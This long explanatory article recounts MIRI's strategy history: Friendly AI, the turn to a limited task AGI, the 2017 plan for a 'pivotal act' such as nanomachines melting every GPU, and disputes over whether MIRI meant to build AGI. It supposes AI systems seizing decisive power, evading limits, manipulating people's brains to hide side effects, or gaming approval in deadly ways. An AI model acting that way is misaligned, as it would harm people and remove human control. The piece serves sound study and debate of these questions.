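# MIRI's earlier plan for a minimal aligned AGI, and the charge that it conflicts with its call for a global halt

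## How MIRI came to want a limited AGI instead of an all-powerful one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 it proposed that some developer build a deliberately limited AI and use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world with AI. Since 2023 it has worked for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and critics say this conflicts with the 2017 plan. That plan was itself a retreat from MIRI's hope, held for more than a decade, for an AI that would take charge of the world's future on humanity's behalf.

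Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI and has shaped its strategy more than anyone else. Nate Soares was its executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became its president. Rob Bensinger works on its communications and has often explained its thinking on internet forums. Much of the evidence about MIRI's aims comes from those forums, mainly LessWrong, and from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote up his theory of AI risk in the mid-2010s.

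Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. An AGI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI's central fear is that someone will build an unaligned AGI that will kill everyone in pursuit of a goal nobody chose.

### The Friendly AI plan

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on July 27, 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described this self-improving "seed AI" as an AI designed to understand and modify itself recursively. The founders expected each round of changes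 to make the AI better at improving itself, until it far surpassed human intelligence.

MIRI at first wanted AGI to be built as soon as possible. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai, who had been arguing with the institute about strategy since 2004, listed three ideas Yudkowsky had held in succession: speed up AGI and trust it to have good values by default, then build a Friendly AI that runs things, then build a more limited AI for particular tasks. MIRI's own later account of the first step is similar. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but Yudkowsky concluded that they were wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem.

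The first two ideas were less distinct than this suggests. The word "Friendly" already appeared in the tax forms, and as early as 2001 Yudkowsky was working out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* what goal system would make an AI benevolent. MIRI says this work changed his mind about the default outcome.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they want to be, wherever those wishes agree. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. The AI would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity, where the gap between what people ask for and what they would want could be much larger. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent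 of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent, and the AI would need less agreement to block an outcome than to steer toward one. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky considered choosing what the AI should want only moderately difficult. He thought the hardest part was finding any way to specify a goal that would not wipe out humanity when a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. For example, an AI that had learned to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also assumed that the careful project would be in a race. It had to solve every part of the problem and start its superintelligence before anyone else hastily built an AI that could merely improve itself.

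The institute expected to run that project. In a video first posted in 2011, whose recording date is unknown, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one. Someone had to do it, he said, and "'Someone' is us." A commenter reshared the clip under Wei Dai's post, where others were disputing how seriously MIRI had ever meant to build such an AI. The video is strong evidence of MIRI's intentions around 2011, since Yudkowsky was explaining why the institute existed and said the task of building the AI fell to it.

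By October 2013 Yudkowsky was putting it a little more loosely. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, pressed MIRI on its choices. Yudkowsky told them that civilization was not handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it." The work could happen outside MIRI, but only in a project that had taken safety extremely seriously from the start, because he saw little hope of handing safety results to some random AGI project decades later.

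Part of his reasoning in that meeting was technical. Each time an AI rewrites its own code, an error can permanently change its goals. Tests on a weaker system also give poor evidence about a superintelligence, which will operate under conditions that the testers could not try. Both worries are most serious for an AI that improves itself without limit, the kind of AI the Friendly AI plan called for.

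### From sovereign to task

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "sovereign" AI, which acts on its own judgment to shape the world's long-term future, from a "genie", which follows orders. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was a sovereign. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky used the name task AGI for a genie whose orders are all limited in scope, so that it can complete each one with bounded effort.

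This was a considerable change in Yudkowsky's view of genies. In 2004 he advised anyone who found a genie in a bottle to lock it away unless it attended to what its owner truly wanted. He thought a genie that warned its owner that a wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway, was hardly different from a bullet. About a decade later, he recommended a heavily restricted genie as the first AGI anyone should try to build.

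The best dated evidence for the switch is Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, first posted on March 15, 2016, which says that MIRI and related organizations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on task AGI. A participant in the 2025 discussion under Wei Dai's post independently recalled an intentional switch "around 2016," but warned that the date might be off. This person remembered the target changing from a sovereign acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes to a minimal AI for science and engineering. The minimal AI was meant to accept correction from its operators and stabilize the world, so that a team of researchers, probably running as computer emulations of human minds, would have time to work on the full problem.

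Yudkowsky was still describing the mission in terms of Friendly AI in October 2013, so the change most likely came between then and early 2016. It is hard to date more precisely because the March 2016 page describes a new research interest rather than a formal change of mission, and Yudkowsky kept using sovereigns as a thinking tool. He advised researchers to list the problems of aligning a sovereign first and then check which of them a task AGI would avoid, because people who started with the easier case tended to overlook problems.

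Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the old goal, humanity's extrapolated wishes, as too complicated a target for anyone's first AI, though a project's members might agree in advance to make it the target for their second. Yudkowsky thought that if AGI was twenty years away or less, nobody was likely to get something so intricate right on the first attempt.

### Why a task AGI looked easier

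The first advantage listed on Arbital is that a task AGI can ask its users about an order it notices is ambiguous, either before or during the work. It also needs only enough power for its task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And its users have less to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine so that it does not kill the patients is hard, but probably simpler than giving it a complete account of everything people value. Yudkowsky's summary was that the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult."

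His standard illustration of what remained was an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. In the 2016 article, Yudkowsky described how this could fail. An AI that learns the goal from a picture held up to a webcam may pursue pink pixels instead. It may paint everything in sight to avoid missing anything that might count as a car. Telling it to keep its impact low could lead it to freeze the world in place, or to tamper with people's brains so that nobody notices the new color. An abort button has to switch off any machines the AI has built as well as the AI. Even an instruction to settle for a good-enough result is unstable, because the AI could rewrite itself into an all-out maximizer and still be following the instruction.

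Limiting the AI's power raised similar difficulties. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* that more resources and intelligence help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the drive to acquire them in many different places. Ability in one field can also come from more general ability, which makes it hard to give an AI the first without the second. One proposal was a "behaviorist genie," an AI that understands the material world deeply, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but has little or no ability to model human minds.

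Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who preferred to train AI on human judgments, doubted that this approach added much safety. In the comments on Arbital, he asked Yudkowsky to imagine slightly altering any genie that is safe when it consults people. The altered version would consult a person only occasionally, and otherwise predict what the person would have said and act on that prediction. Christiano argued that it would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have, or if it predicted badly. He thought bad predictions would mostly cause ordinary mistakes, since a machine can foresee that users won't give orders that get them killed without a subtle grasp of human values. He also argued that the original genie would be at a crippling disadvantage because it needs a human for every decision of any length.

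Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito safely, keeping its side effects small and reporting any large ones, without being able to predict what humanity would think of burrito-making machines. He thought that kind of restraint would be much easier to learn than predicting people in general. He also suspected that a powerful system built to win approval would search out proposals that people would approve by mistake and that would then kill them. The case for the task AGI rested on his judgment that a sovereign is much harder to build than a genie, and he put the chance of that at only somewhat better than even. He allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going from genie to sovereign would add perhaps 1 percent. The two did not settle the matter, and neither had experimental evidence.

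### What the limited AI was for

A safe, limited AGI does little good if the next developer can still build an unsafe one. MIRI calls the time during which someone could cause a global catastrophe in this way the acute risk period. The task AGI was meant to end that period through a pivotal act, an action that changes the strategic situation so much that no one can soon destroy the world with AI. The earlier Arbital wording, which the forum discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* preserves, applied "pivotal" to any event with a decisive outcome, good or bad, including the destruction of the world. The definition changed in late 2021 to cover only the good outcomes.

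Yudkowsky wanted to keep the bar for a "pivotal act" high, so that nobody could stretch the term to cover work that is merely useful. One of his examples was an AI that scans fifty researchers' brains and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them far more time to solve alignment, though they might still fail. A participant in the 2025 discussion under Wei Dai's post remembered suggesting at MIRI that an AI might instead earn billions of dollars, and being told that the act had to be much bigger than that. Google Maps is perfectly safe but cannot perform a pivotal act, so the design question was which pivotal act demands the least of an AI.

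An AI that can do something on this scale at its users' command gives those users a great deal of power, a problem Yudkowsky conceded on Arbital and called moral hazard. Users of a task AGI may be tempted to grab power every time they give it an order, whereas the builders of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special advantage over other people. Extrapolated volition had been attractive partly because it gave programmers little opportunity to impose their own wishes, and the move to a task AGI gave up much of that protection.

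The participant who had suggested earning billions also recalled that MIRI's people expected the first AGI to be so far ahead of its competitors that its builders could make it much less efficient than it might have been and still outclass everyone. Such a lead would answer Christiano's worry about a crippling disadvantage. It would also mean that, for a time, no rival could stop whoever controlled the AGI.

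## The 2017 plan, step by step

MIRI (2017) published the plan on December 1, 2017, in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, a post mostly about hiring and money. MIRI worked backward from the future it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached something people could do immediately. This method finds the most likely route to success, but that route may still usually fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose the world has a 10 percent chance of surviving AGI, and 6 of those 10 percentage points come from one path. That path accounts for most of the good outcomes, even though the overall chance of a bad outcome is 90 percent.

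The plan had eight steps, listed in reverse order from the distant future to the research of 2017. Bensinger later said the plan described what MIRI thought the world needed, not what MIRI itself would do.

### From a good future back to a limited AGI

Step 1 is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say confidently what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs step 2, a stable period in which decision-makers can improve their judgment and researchers can solve alignment for AIs that act on their own. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017 and published in 2022, Bensinger guessed that this would take decades of experience with working AGIs.

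Step 3 is to end the acute risk period, because a stable period can't begin while some developer might kill everyone. MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go very badly if people made them under that threat.

Step 4 is a technology that can end the danger. MIRI believed several future technologies might do this, but expected AGI to arrive before any of them. It therefore thought the most likely way to get one in time was step 5, in which task AGIs develop it. MIRI reasoned that if anyone could use early AGI safely at all, a project could safely automate the fairly small set of science and engineering tasks required. Step 6 is to build a minimal aligned AGI that can do those tasks.

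This chain does not include an agreement among governments to stop building AGI. MIRI called the chain its "mainline" scenario and added in a footnote that other, unnamed paths were less likely but still deserved some of the world's resources.

### What "minimal" means

"Minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" refers to the system's capabilities. Bensinger clarified this in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* after some readers took the phrase to mean an AGI with the least alignment its builders considered acceptable. He wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety, while giving it no more ability than the job requires, because each capability they have to align adds difficulty and another place where something can go wrong.

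The risk of failure could grow quickly with the number of capabilities developers need to align. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 0.9 probability of aligning each capability, and that success with one is independent of success with the others. The probability of aligning all of them is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, for three capabilities and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, for ten.

The result depends heavily on the capabilities failing independently. If one shared flaw would ruin every capability at once, and developers have a 90 percent chance of avoiding it, that chance is the same with three capabilities or ten, so keeping the system minimal gains them nothing. A commenter under Bensinger's post raised a similar doubt, arguing that someone who understands addition can build a perfect adding machine and someone who doesn't will build a hopeless one, so it is hard to picture a minimal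 one.

Bensinger wrote that developers should not rely on the system being weak, and that a good plan should work or fail safely even if the AI turns out much smarter than intended. Another reader asked about a project that left one problem unsolved, expected it to cause trouble only at a larger scale, and so kept its AI small. The reply was that a project that relied heavily on this for its first AGI would already be in serious trouble, and that it is better to have an AI that never looks for solutions to the wrong problem than one that looks but fails because it lacks the hardware.

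### The strawberry task

MIRI measures the alignment such a system needs by whether it could safely and reliably put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. Nobody knows how to make such a pair, so the AI would need to invent powerful new technology, but the instruction itself involves very little of what people value. In the discussion under *Six Dimensions*, Bensinger judged the task similar in difficulty and kind to what an AGI must do to keep others from destroying the world. He thought it vastly easier than getting an AI to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. If people knew how to get an AGI to do the strawberry task safely, he would put humanity's odds of surviving and flourishing in double digits.

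Another participant suspected that the strawberry task was the harder of the two, because a utility function, the scale on which an agent ranks outcomes, might have a short mathematical description, while "without undesirable side effects" involves too much detail about what people find undesirable to have one. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows of a human utility function to copy. He thought working out what people would want in situations far beyond their experience was much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

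Bensinger granted that the skeptic might be right about difficulty, but he thought time was the problem. Once people can build AGI, its first builders may have only a few months or years before someone else destroys the world, and he did not believe anyone could get extrapolated volition running that quickly. He also thought that getting extrapolated volition 95 percent right carried a far greater risk of vast suffering than getting a strawberry AGI 95 percent right.

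Bensinger suggested making the AI think only about a small volume of space, perhaps five cubic feet, though he knew of no research that would lead to this. A commenter objected that an AI building nanotechnology inside a one-meter cube and ignoring everything outside it could release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in an AI as smart as physics allows, but he had in mind one only slightly smarter than people, perhaps working in Antarctica or on the Moon while its operators watched for dangerous waste. The strawberry task is easier to describe than extrapolated volition, but doing it safely still requires limiting side effects, and nobody had a way to do that.

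### The project and its research

Building an AI this carefully takes time, and a careless rival could finish first. Step 7a is therefore a technological lead held by a "strategically adequate" project, a term MIRI later changed to "operationally adequate." MIRI listed seven criteria for such a project. Yudkowsky's document merges two of them, security mindset and priority for alignment, and describes several levels for each of the resulting six, from a token effort to an adequate one and sometimes beyond.

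| Criterion | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the idea of aligning AGI has control | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff may keep discoveries unpublished, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
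| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves as dictator | Leaders commit to something like extrapolated volition in the long run and put avoiding harm first in the short run |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically obey them | A proven alignment thinker leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority |
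| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Bensinger thought "trustworthy command" and "commitment to the common good" were the least clear of these. He explained trustworthy command partly as a rule that non-technical leaders can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. He said a commitment to the common good included having enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounded good.

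The standards are strict because Yudkowsky expected the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to use. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. A thief who got only the key ideas might build an unaligned version with a tenth of the labor. The project therefore had to keep its ideas secret as well as its code, and to be far enough ahead of other projects to wait that long.

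Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argued that a small team working fast and in secret can't trust its own checking. Cryptographers publish security proofs for the whole research community to attack, yet some systems proved secure have failed years later because a proof rested on a wrong assumption. Dai's main respondent replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure against certain kinds of attack. Dai wanted something like thousands of first-rate researchers examining an AGI design for years or decades, which research closure rules out. Yudkowsky relied instead on someone inside the project noticing the deep problems before they did harm.

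A lead is also of little use to developers who don't understand what they have built. Step 7b requires them to know what problem each part of the AI is working on and how the parts interact. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. The developers would have to state and check every assumption behind their claim that the AI was safe, and could change the AI only in ways that kept it understandable.

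Not every kind of AI permits this, so in step 8 the field's leading researchers have to steer early toward designs that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that with most other approaches, alignment after the fact would take years and could easily use up a two-year lead. It aimed its own research at step 8 and said that no existing project met all the conditions in step 7a.

### Destroying every GPU

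The project must then use its lead to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train advanced AI. The AGI would design tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU. This stands in for a different act, which he has not made public and considers easier to align. He says any act powerful enough would be politically unacceptable, so he uses one that he can truthfully say he doesn't plan to carry out. Dai, who knew of the secret act, thought it had similar problems.

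The example shows roughly how capable even a minimal AGI would have to be. It would have to invent machines that nobody can now build, and they would have to survive outdoors, search the whole planet, recognize GPUs, and leave people and vital infrastructure unharmed. Yudkowsky thinks that working in such a complicated environment makes this act much harder to align than it needs to be, but that any alternative would take roughly as much power.

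Yudkowsky explained why a weaker AI wouldn't do in passages of *AGI Ruin* (2022) that Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. If human ingenuity were enough, someone could stop them already. The AI therefore has to come up with things its makers could not, and Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do this would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe. Having a language model spread scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might be nice, he wrote, but it would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

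This reasoning assumes that what people can do without AGI stays much the same. Critch, an AI safety researcher, had argued earlier in 2022 that this would change. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably build other surprising systems, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed such systems possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation that had not been feasible before.

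### The day after

Dai objected that even if the GPUs were gone, the AI race "would just restart the day after with everyone building new GPUs." Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in a forum discussion in late 2021, when he refused to count bombing every chip factory as a pivotal act. He said people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find algorithms good enough to run AGI on old hardware.

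He answered that, in the GPU example, the tiny machines would remain and stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until someone chose to lift the ban. Another participant pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study the machines and invent a chip the machines didn't recognize. The reply was that the operators might well need to take further steps, but would by then have the means to do so.

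The danger of a restart also depends on what people build up during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) considers a negotiated deal under which the world keeps making chips and total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033. It uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster, and calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, this self-improvement would run 25 times faster than it would have without the deal. Melting the GPUs would prevent a stockpile of them, but researchers could still discover better algorithms, which a group that escaped the ban could use at once.

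Dai's objection therefore works against a single act of destruction but is weaker against a permanent ban. A permanent ban is difficult because someone has to run it. In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky expected the first task AGI to be too limited to defend against a true superintelligence, or to supervise other AGI projects while leaving them much freedom. Its operators would find it hard enough to keep their own system safe. It would be simplest to run every further AGI task on the same machine, which would give its operators a veto over everything anyone did with AGI. They could forbid intelligence enhancement or the emulation of human minds, or block extrapolated volition forever. Yudkowsky thought a future in which nearly all minds were emulations without civil rights could be much worse than extinction. He therefore wanted the project's leaders to be committed to the common good before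 they had an AGI.

One commenter concluded that Bensinger wanted an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone. Bensinger replied that he wanted a wonderful long-run future, and that something had to keep humanity from destroying itself during the decades of work needed to reach it. He admitted that the arrangement carried serious risks and moral hazards, whether a company or a government ran it, but thought it was better than giving up and dying.

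### The cost of intending it

Critch argued that planning to shut down rivals by force does harm long before anyone has an AGI. Other labs will fear that the planning lab will do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake, so they will race harder to carry out a pivotal act first. The planning lab also has to employ people willing to break property laws and cross national borders to wreck other people's equipment. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good. Critch thought these effects might outweigh the benefits of the act or prevent it.

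Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could do the job, and concluded that no single institution should attempt it. He proposed a "pivotal process" in which several states and companies each do part of the work. His example was a much more secure internet, plus a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the devices and others install them in their own countries, so the world would change piece by piece. He did not promise that humanity would manage this, and he left aside whether the network would be enough.

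Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how those people would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Another commenter asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

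These questions show that Critch's network would need coercion too, unless every country agreed to join, but they don't answer his point about motives. Countries that help build a shared system have less reason to race than labs that expect a competitor to destroy their hardware. MIRI's own criteria make the distrust worse, because outsiders can't check the good intentions of a project that hides its code and ideas. Critch was relieved that, as far as he could tell in 2022, none of the successful AGI labs was aiming to carry out a pivotal act alone.

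## Who was supposed to build it

Whether MIRI has contradicted itself depends partly on who it expected to build the limited AGI. If MIRI planned to build it itself, it now wants governments to forbid what it once intended to do. If it was describing how a careful developer should act, it was advising people who were likely to build AGI anyway.

MIRI didn't name a builder in the eight steps it published in 2017. It wrote that AGI might be developed by anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration, and that it hoped to share its insights with leading and up-and-coming developers, which suggests an advisory role. It also wrote that no existing project met its conditions and that it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold." It didn't list them, so a project with MIRI at its center could have been one.

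### Bensinger's accounts

At least two readers mistook the eight steps for "MIRI's organizational plan," and Bensinger wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* partly to correct them. He said the list was "what we'd be least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI." Its own work concerned step 8, steering the field toward designs that people can align. It was trying to clear up its confusion about that step so that AGI developers would later be better able to choose such designs.

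Bensinger's denial is plain, but it covers only what MIRI was doing when he wrote it. He didn't say what MIRI would do if its research succeeded and nobody else seemed fit to use the results.

A reader named Issa pointed out in the comments that MIRI had promised to explain its strategy further and apparently hadn't. In a reply written after November 2018, Bensinger again separated MIRI's plans for itself from its model of "some of the things humanity likely needs to do." MIRI had published an update on its own plans that November, but Bensinger said it had held back the model because some of the topics were sensitive and it had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. Issa, who followed MIRI closely, still could not tell how the parts of the plan fitted together about a year or more after it came out, and asked what the other paths to a good outcome were. Issa also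 remarked that MIRI had never explained why it gave up on building a sovereign first.

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions* already contained some of the missing explanation, but MIRI held it back for more than four years. When it was published in 2022, Bensinger said that the staff had often wanted to publish it but had never managed a revision they liked. In it, Yudkowsky answered a question about what minimal, adequate and good performance by an AGI project would look like, using standards that could apply to any project. One of his examples concerns Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. This supports Bensinger's account, since Yudkowsky was judging other people's projects in a document that MIRI then kept private.

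The same document doesn't rule out MIRI, though. Yudkowsky wanted a project to have enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals, and he counted "closed insights" among those resources, along with computing power and labor. MIRI could never have matched Google's computing power, but a small group with an important enough secret might not have needed to. He also wanted a proven alignment thinker to lead the technical work. By his standards, such a person would have been hard to find outside MIRI, so even a project that began elsewhere might have ended up with MIRI's people in charge.

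Rob Bensinger returned to the subject in late 2022, after writing up a challenge from Yudkowsky and Soares to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for AGI, as OpenAI had recently done. When a commenter asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger replied that he would advise groups at the frontier to aim for a pivotal act, and to pick whichever sufficient act was easiest to align. "MIRI itself isn't pushing the AI capabilities frontier," he wrote, so it needed a different kind of plan, one for solving alignment. He said MIRI had no such plan at the time, but would put everything it had into any research idea that showed significant hope, as it had done with its research from 2017 to 2020.

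One reader objected to his advice to the labs, seeing a huge difference between thinking that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to companies at the frontier. The reader argued that a pivotal act takes very good judgment, and that people who work on advancing AI had already shown that theirs was poor. Another reader, when told that MIRI wasn't developing an AGI, answered that MIRI still "wants to build an FAI," meaning a Friendly AI. Years after Bensinger's first denial, some people who followed MIRI had not accepted it or had never heard of it.

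Bensinger was in a good position to know. When he answered a charge of hypocrisy in 2026, he mentioned that he had been at MIRI for 13 years, which covers the whole period in which it favored a task AGI. He first made the denial well before MIRI began campaigning for a halt, so he can't have invented it to protect that campaign. But he works in communications rather than research, and he said in 2022 that he was giving his own view, not trying to speak for everyone at MIRI. He doesn't say in any of these posts that MIRI hoped to build the system itself.

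His denial is still hard to reconcile with the 2011 video in which Yudkowsky said that MIRI's job was to build a Friendly AI. A 2013 MIRI article, which Wei Dai quotes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, helps explain the discrepancy. According to the article, Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "in particular — or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. Someone who thinks this way can spend years on research without trying to develop an AGI, and still expect that he or people very like him will eventually build one. Bensinger and Yudkowsky could both have been telling the truth if they were talking about different stages. Or MIRI may have changed its mind between 2013 and 2017, as it did about sovereigns.

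### What people around MIRI remember

Dai's post originally said that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI that would "take over the world" to reduce the threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to this wording, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, joined the argument. Dai changed the phrase to "a world-altering Friendly AI" but kept the claim that MIRI meant to build it.

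Taylor had worked at MIRI while it favored the task AGI. She remembered people there discussing possible pivotal acts, such as melting all the GPUs. She also remembered asking whether something less than AGI, such as "weak nanotech," might be enough. Her colleagues "didn't buy it," because they thought a pivotal act needed an aligned task AGI. Taylor had also suggested earning billions of dollars instead.

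None of this establishes who would have built the AGI. When Habryka took Taylor to mean that MIRI planned to take over the world, she replied that she hadn't said so. She thought MIRI was encouraging pivotal acts in general, but that it was unclear how far it was trying to carry one out itself. She also said it was hard to judge how much influence MIRI believed it had, partly because its work was secret.

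Habryka had never thought of building an AGI as MIRI's main plan. For about a decade, he had averaged several hours a week with MIRI researchers. As he understood it, they were trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field that could help, and improve the judgment of the people who would make the important decisions about AGI. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from telling whoever builds a powerful AI, preferably someone with as much legitimacy as possible, how to use it well. He said he did the latter "all the time" and thought more people should.

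Habryka made an exception for the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default, a period he said he understood much less well. He found it plausible that much more of MIRI's strategy was then about building an AI, and at one point he described the confidential research as "possibly in an attempt to maybe just build an aligned AI system." After rereading some of the older debates, he was also more convinced than before that people had seriously argued for building one. But he objected to treating it as common knowledge that MIRI intended to do so, which he couldn't rule out but didn't think very likely.

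Dai did think it likely. Dai's dispute with Yudkowsky more than twelve years earlier was over the sovereign, but Dai believed that a plan to build a more limited AI had lasted "quite a bit after that," probably into the years when Habryka knew MIRI. Dai guessed that Habryka might have got a different impression because people at MIRI wanted different things. Dai thought Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI and also had the most power at MIRI.

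This would explain why honest witnesses gave such different accounts. Habryka could have spent years talking to researchers who saw themselves as helping the field, while the person with the most say over strategy hoped for something more ambitious. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, has similarly said that different people there champion different projects, and that the membership has changed so much that MIRI is "nearly a ship of Theseus." If that is right, there may not have been one intention that all of MIRI shared.

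Dai's evidence about the later years is thin, however. Dai had not belonged to any of the in-person communities around MIRI, called the explanation a guess, and had little interest in finding out how long the plan had lasted, since the post was about an earlier plan. Dai did know Yudkowsky's secret pivotal act, which suggests some access to MIRI's private thinking, but Dai could have known the act without knowing whose AGI would carry it out.

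Another participant in the thread, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, remembered a plan somewhere between building and advising. MIRI would work out the concepts someone would need to get a minimal AGI, capable of shutting down AI research, from an AI field on the verge of AGI. MIRI's research would supply the missing piece, and the rest of the field nearly everything else. The participant now thinks this plan had many important flaws. This account also leaves open who would have put the pieces together, which could have been a lab that had learned from MIRI or MIRI researchers who had moved to a lab.

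Elsewhere in the discussion, a researcher who Dai said had spent years working toward a task AGI explained that the plan was to try to solve alignment and, if that succeeded, use the AI to end the acute risk period, but "if you don't solve it you don't build it." On this view, no one ever decided to build an AGI, though some people were willing to if the research went far better than it did. Bensinger's "not trying to develop AGI" would then be accurate, and so would Dai's belief that some people at MIRI were prepared to develop one.

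### The confidential years

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Sabien said this was because MIRI was afraid of speeding up progress toward superintelligence. A method for making an AI easier to understand might also make it easier to build. Sabien thought critics made too much of the policy, and said the policy wasn't the reason MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending.

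The policy matters a great deal to this dispute because it applied when MIRI was doing the most research, so outsiders know least about its busiest period. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and its spending and staff were both largest in 2020. Sabien recalled an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and rested on a speculative idea. He thought it was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He didn't say what the idea was, so it could have been a technique to pass on to the labs or an early piece of an AI system that MIRI would have built itself.

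MIRI's published statements about this research fit either possibility. Its 2018 announcement, as quoted in an AI-generated history posted in the 2025 discussion, described looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization." MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train modern AI. Step 8 requires this kind of research, since the field can't choose an easily aligned design until someone has found one. A group that wanted to build its own AGI and didn't trust existing methods would also need it. It isn't obvious who besides MIRI would have used the new foundations, because the leading labs had already invested heavily in gradient descent and would have needed a strong reason to start again.

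Secrecy also fits awkwardly with the adviser's role. In 2017 MIRI said it wanted to share its insights with developers, but a year later it was keeping most of them to itself. The two policies don't strictly conflict, since MIRI could have passed its insights privately to a lab it trusted. The secrecy also isn't good evidence of a hidden plan to build AGI, because MIRI's stated fear would apply just as much to research it meant for others. But if MIRI had been working toward its own AGI in 2019, outsiders shouldn't expect to have seen a document about it, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

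Because of this gap, much of the evidence is memory, and memory of this kind can be badly wrong. In the discussion under the fundraising appeal, a critic described from memory what Yudkowsky had written on Facebook around 2015 or 2016 about which kind of AI was likely to lead to AGI. The critic stood by the story when another commenter doubted it, but later found the old exchanges, saw that the recollection was wrong in important details, and added a warning to treat it as unreliable. The witnesses in Dai's thread were thinking back over about the same stretch of time.

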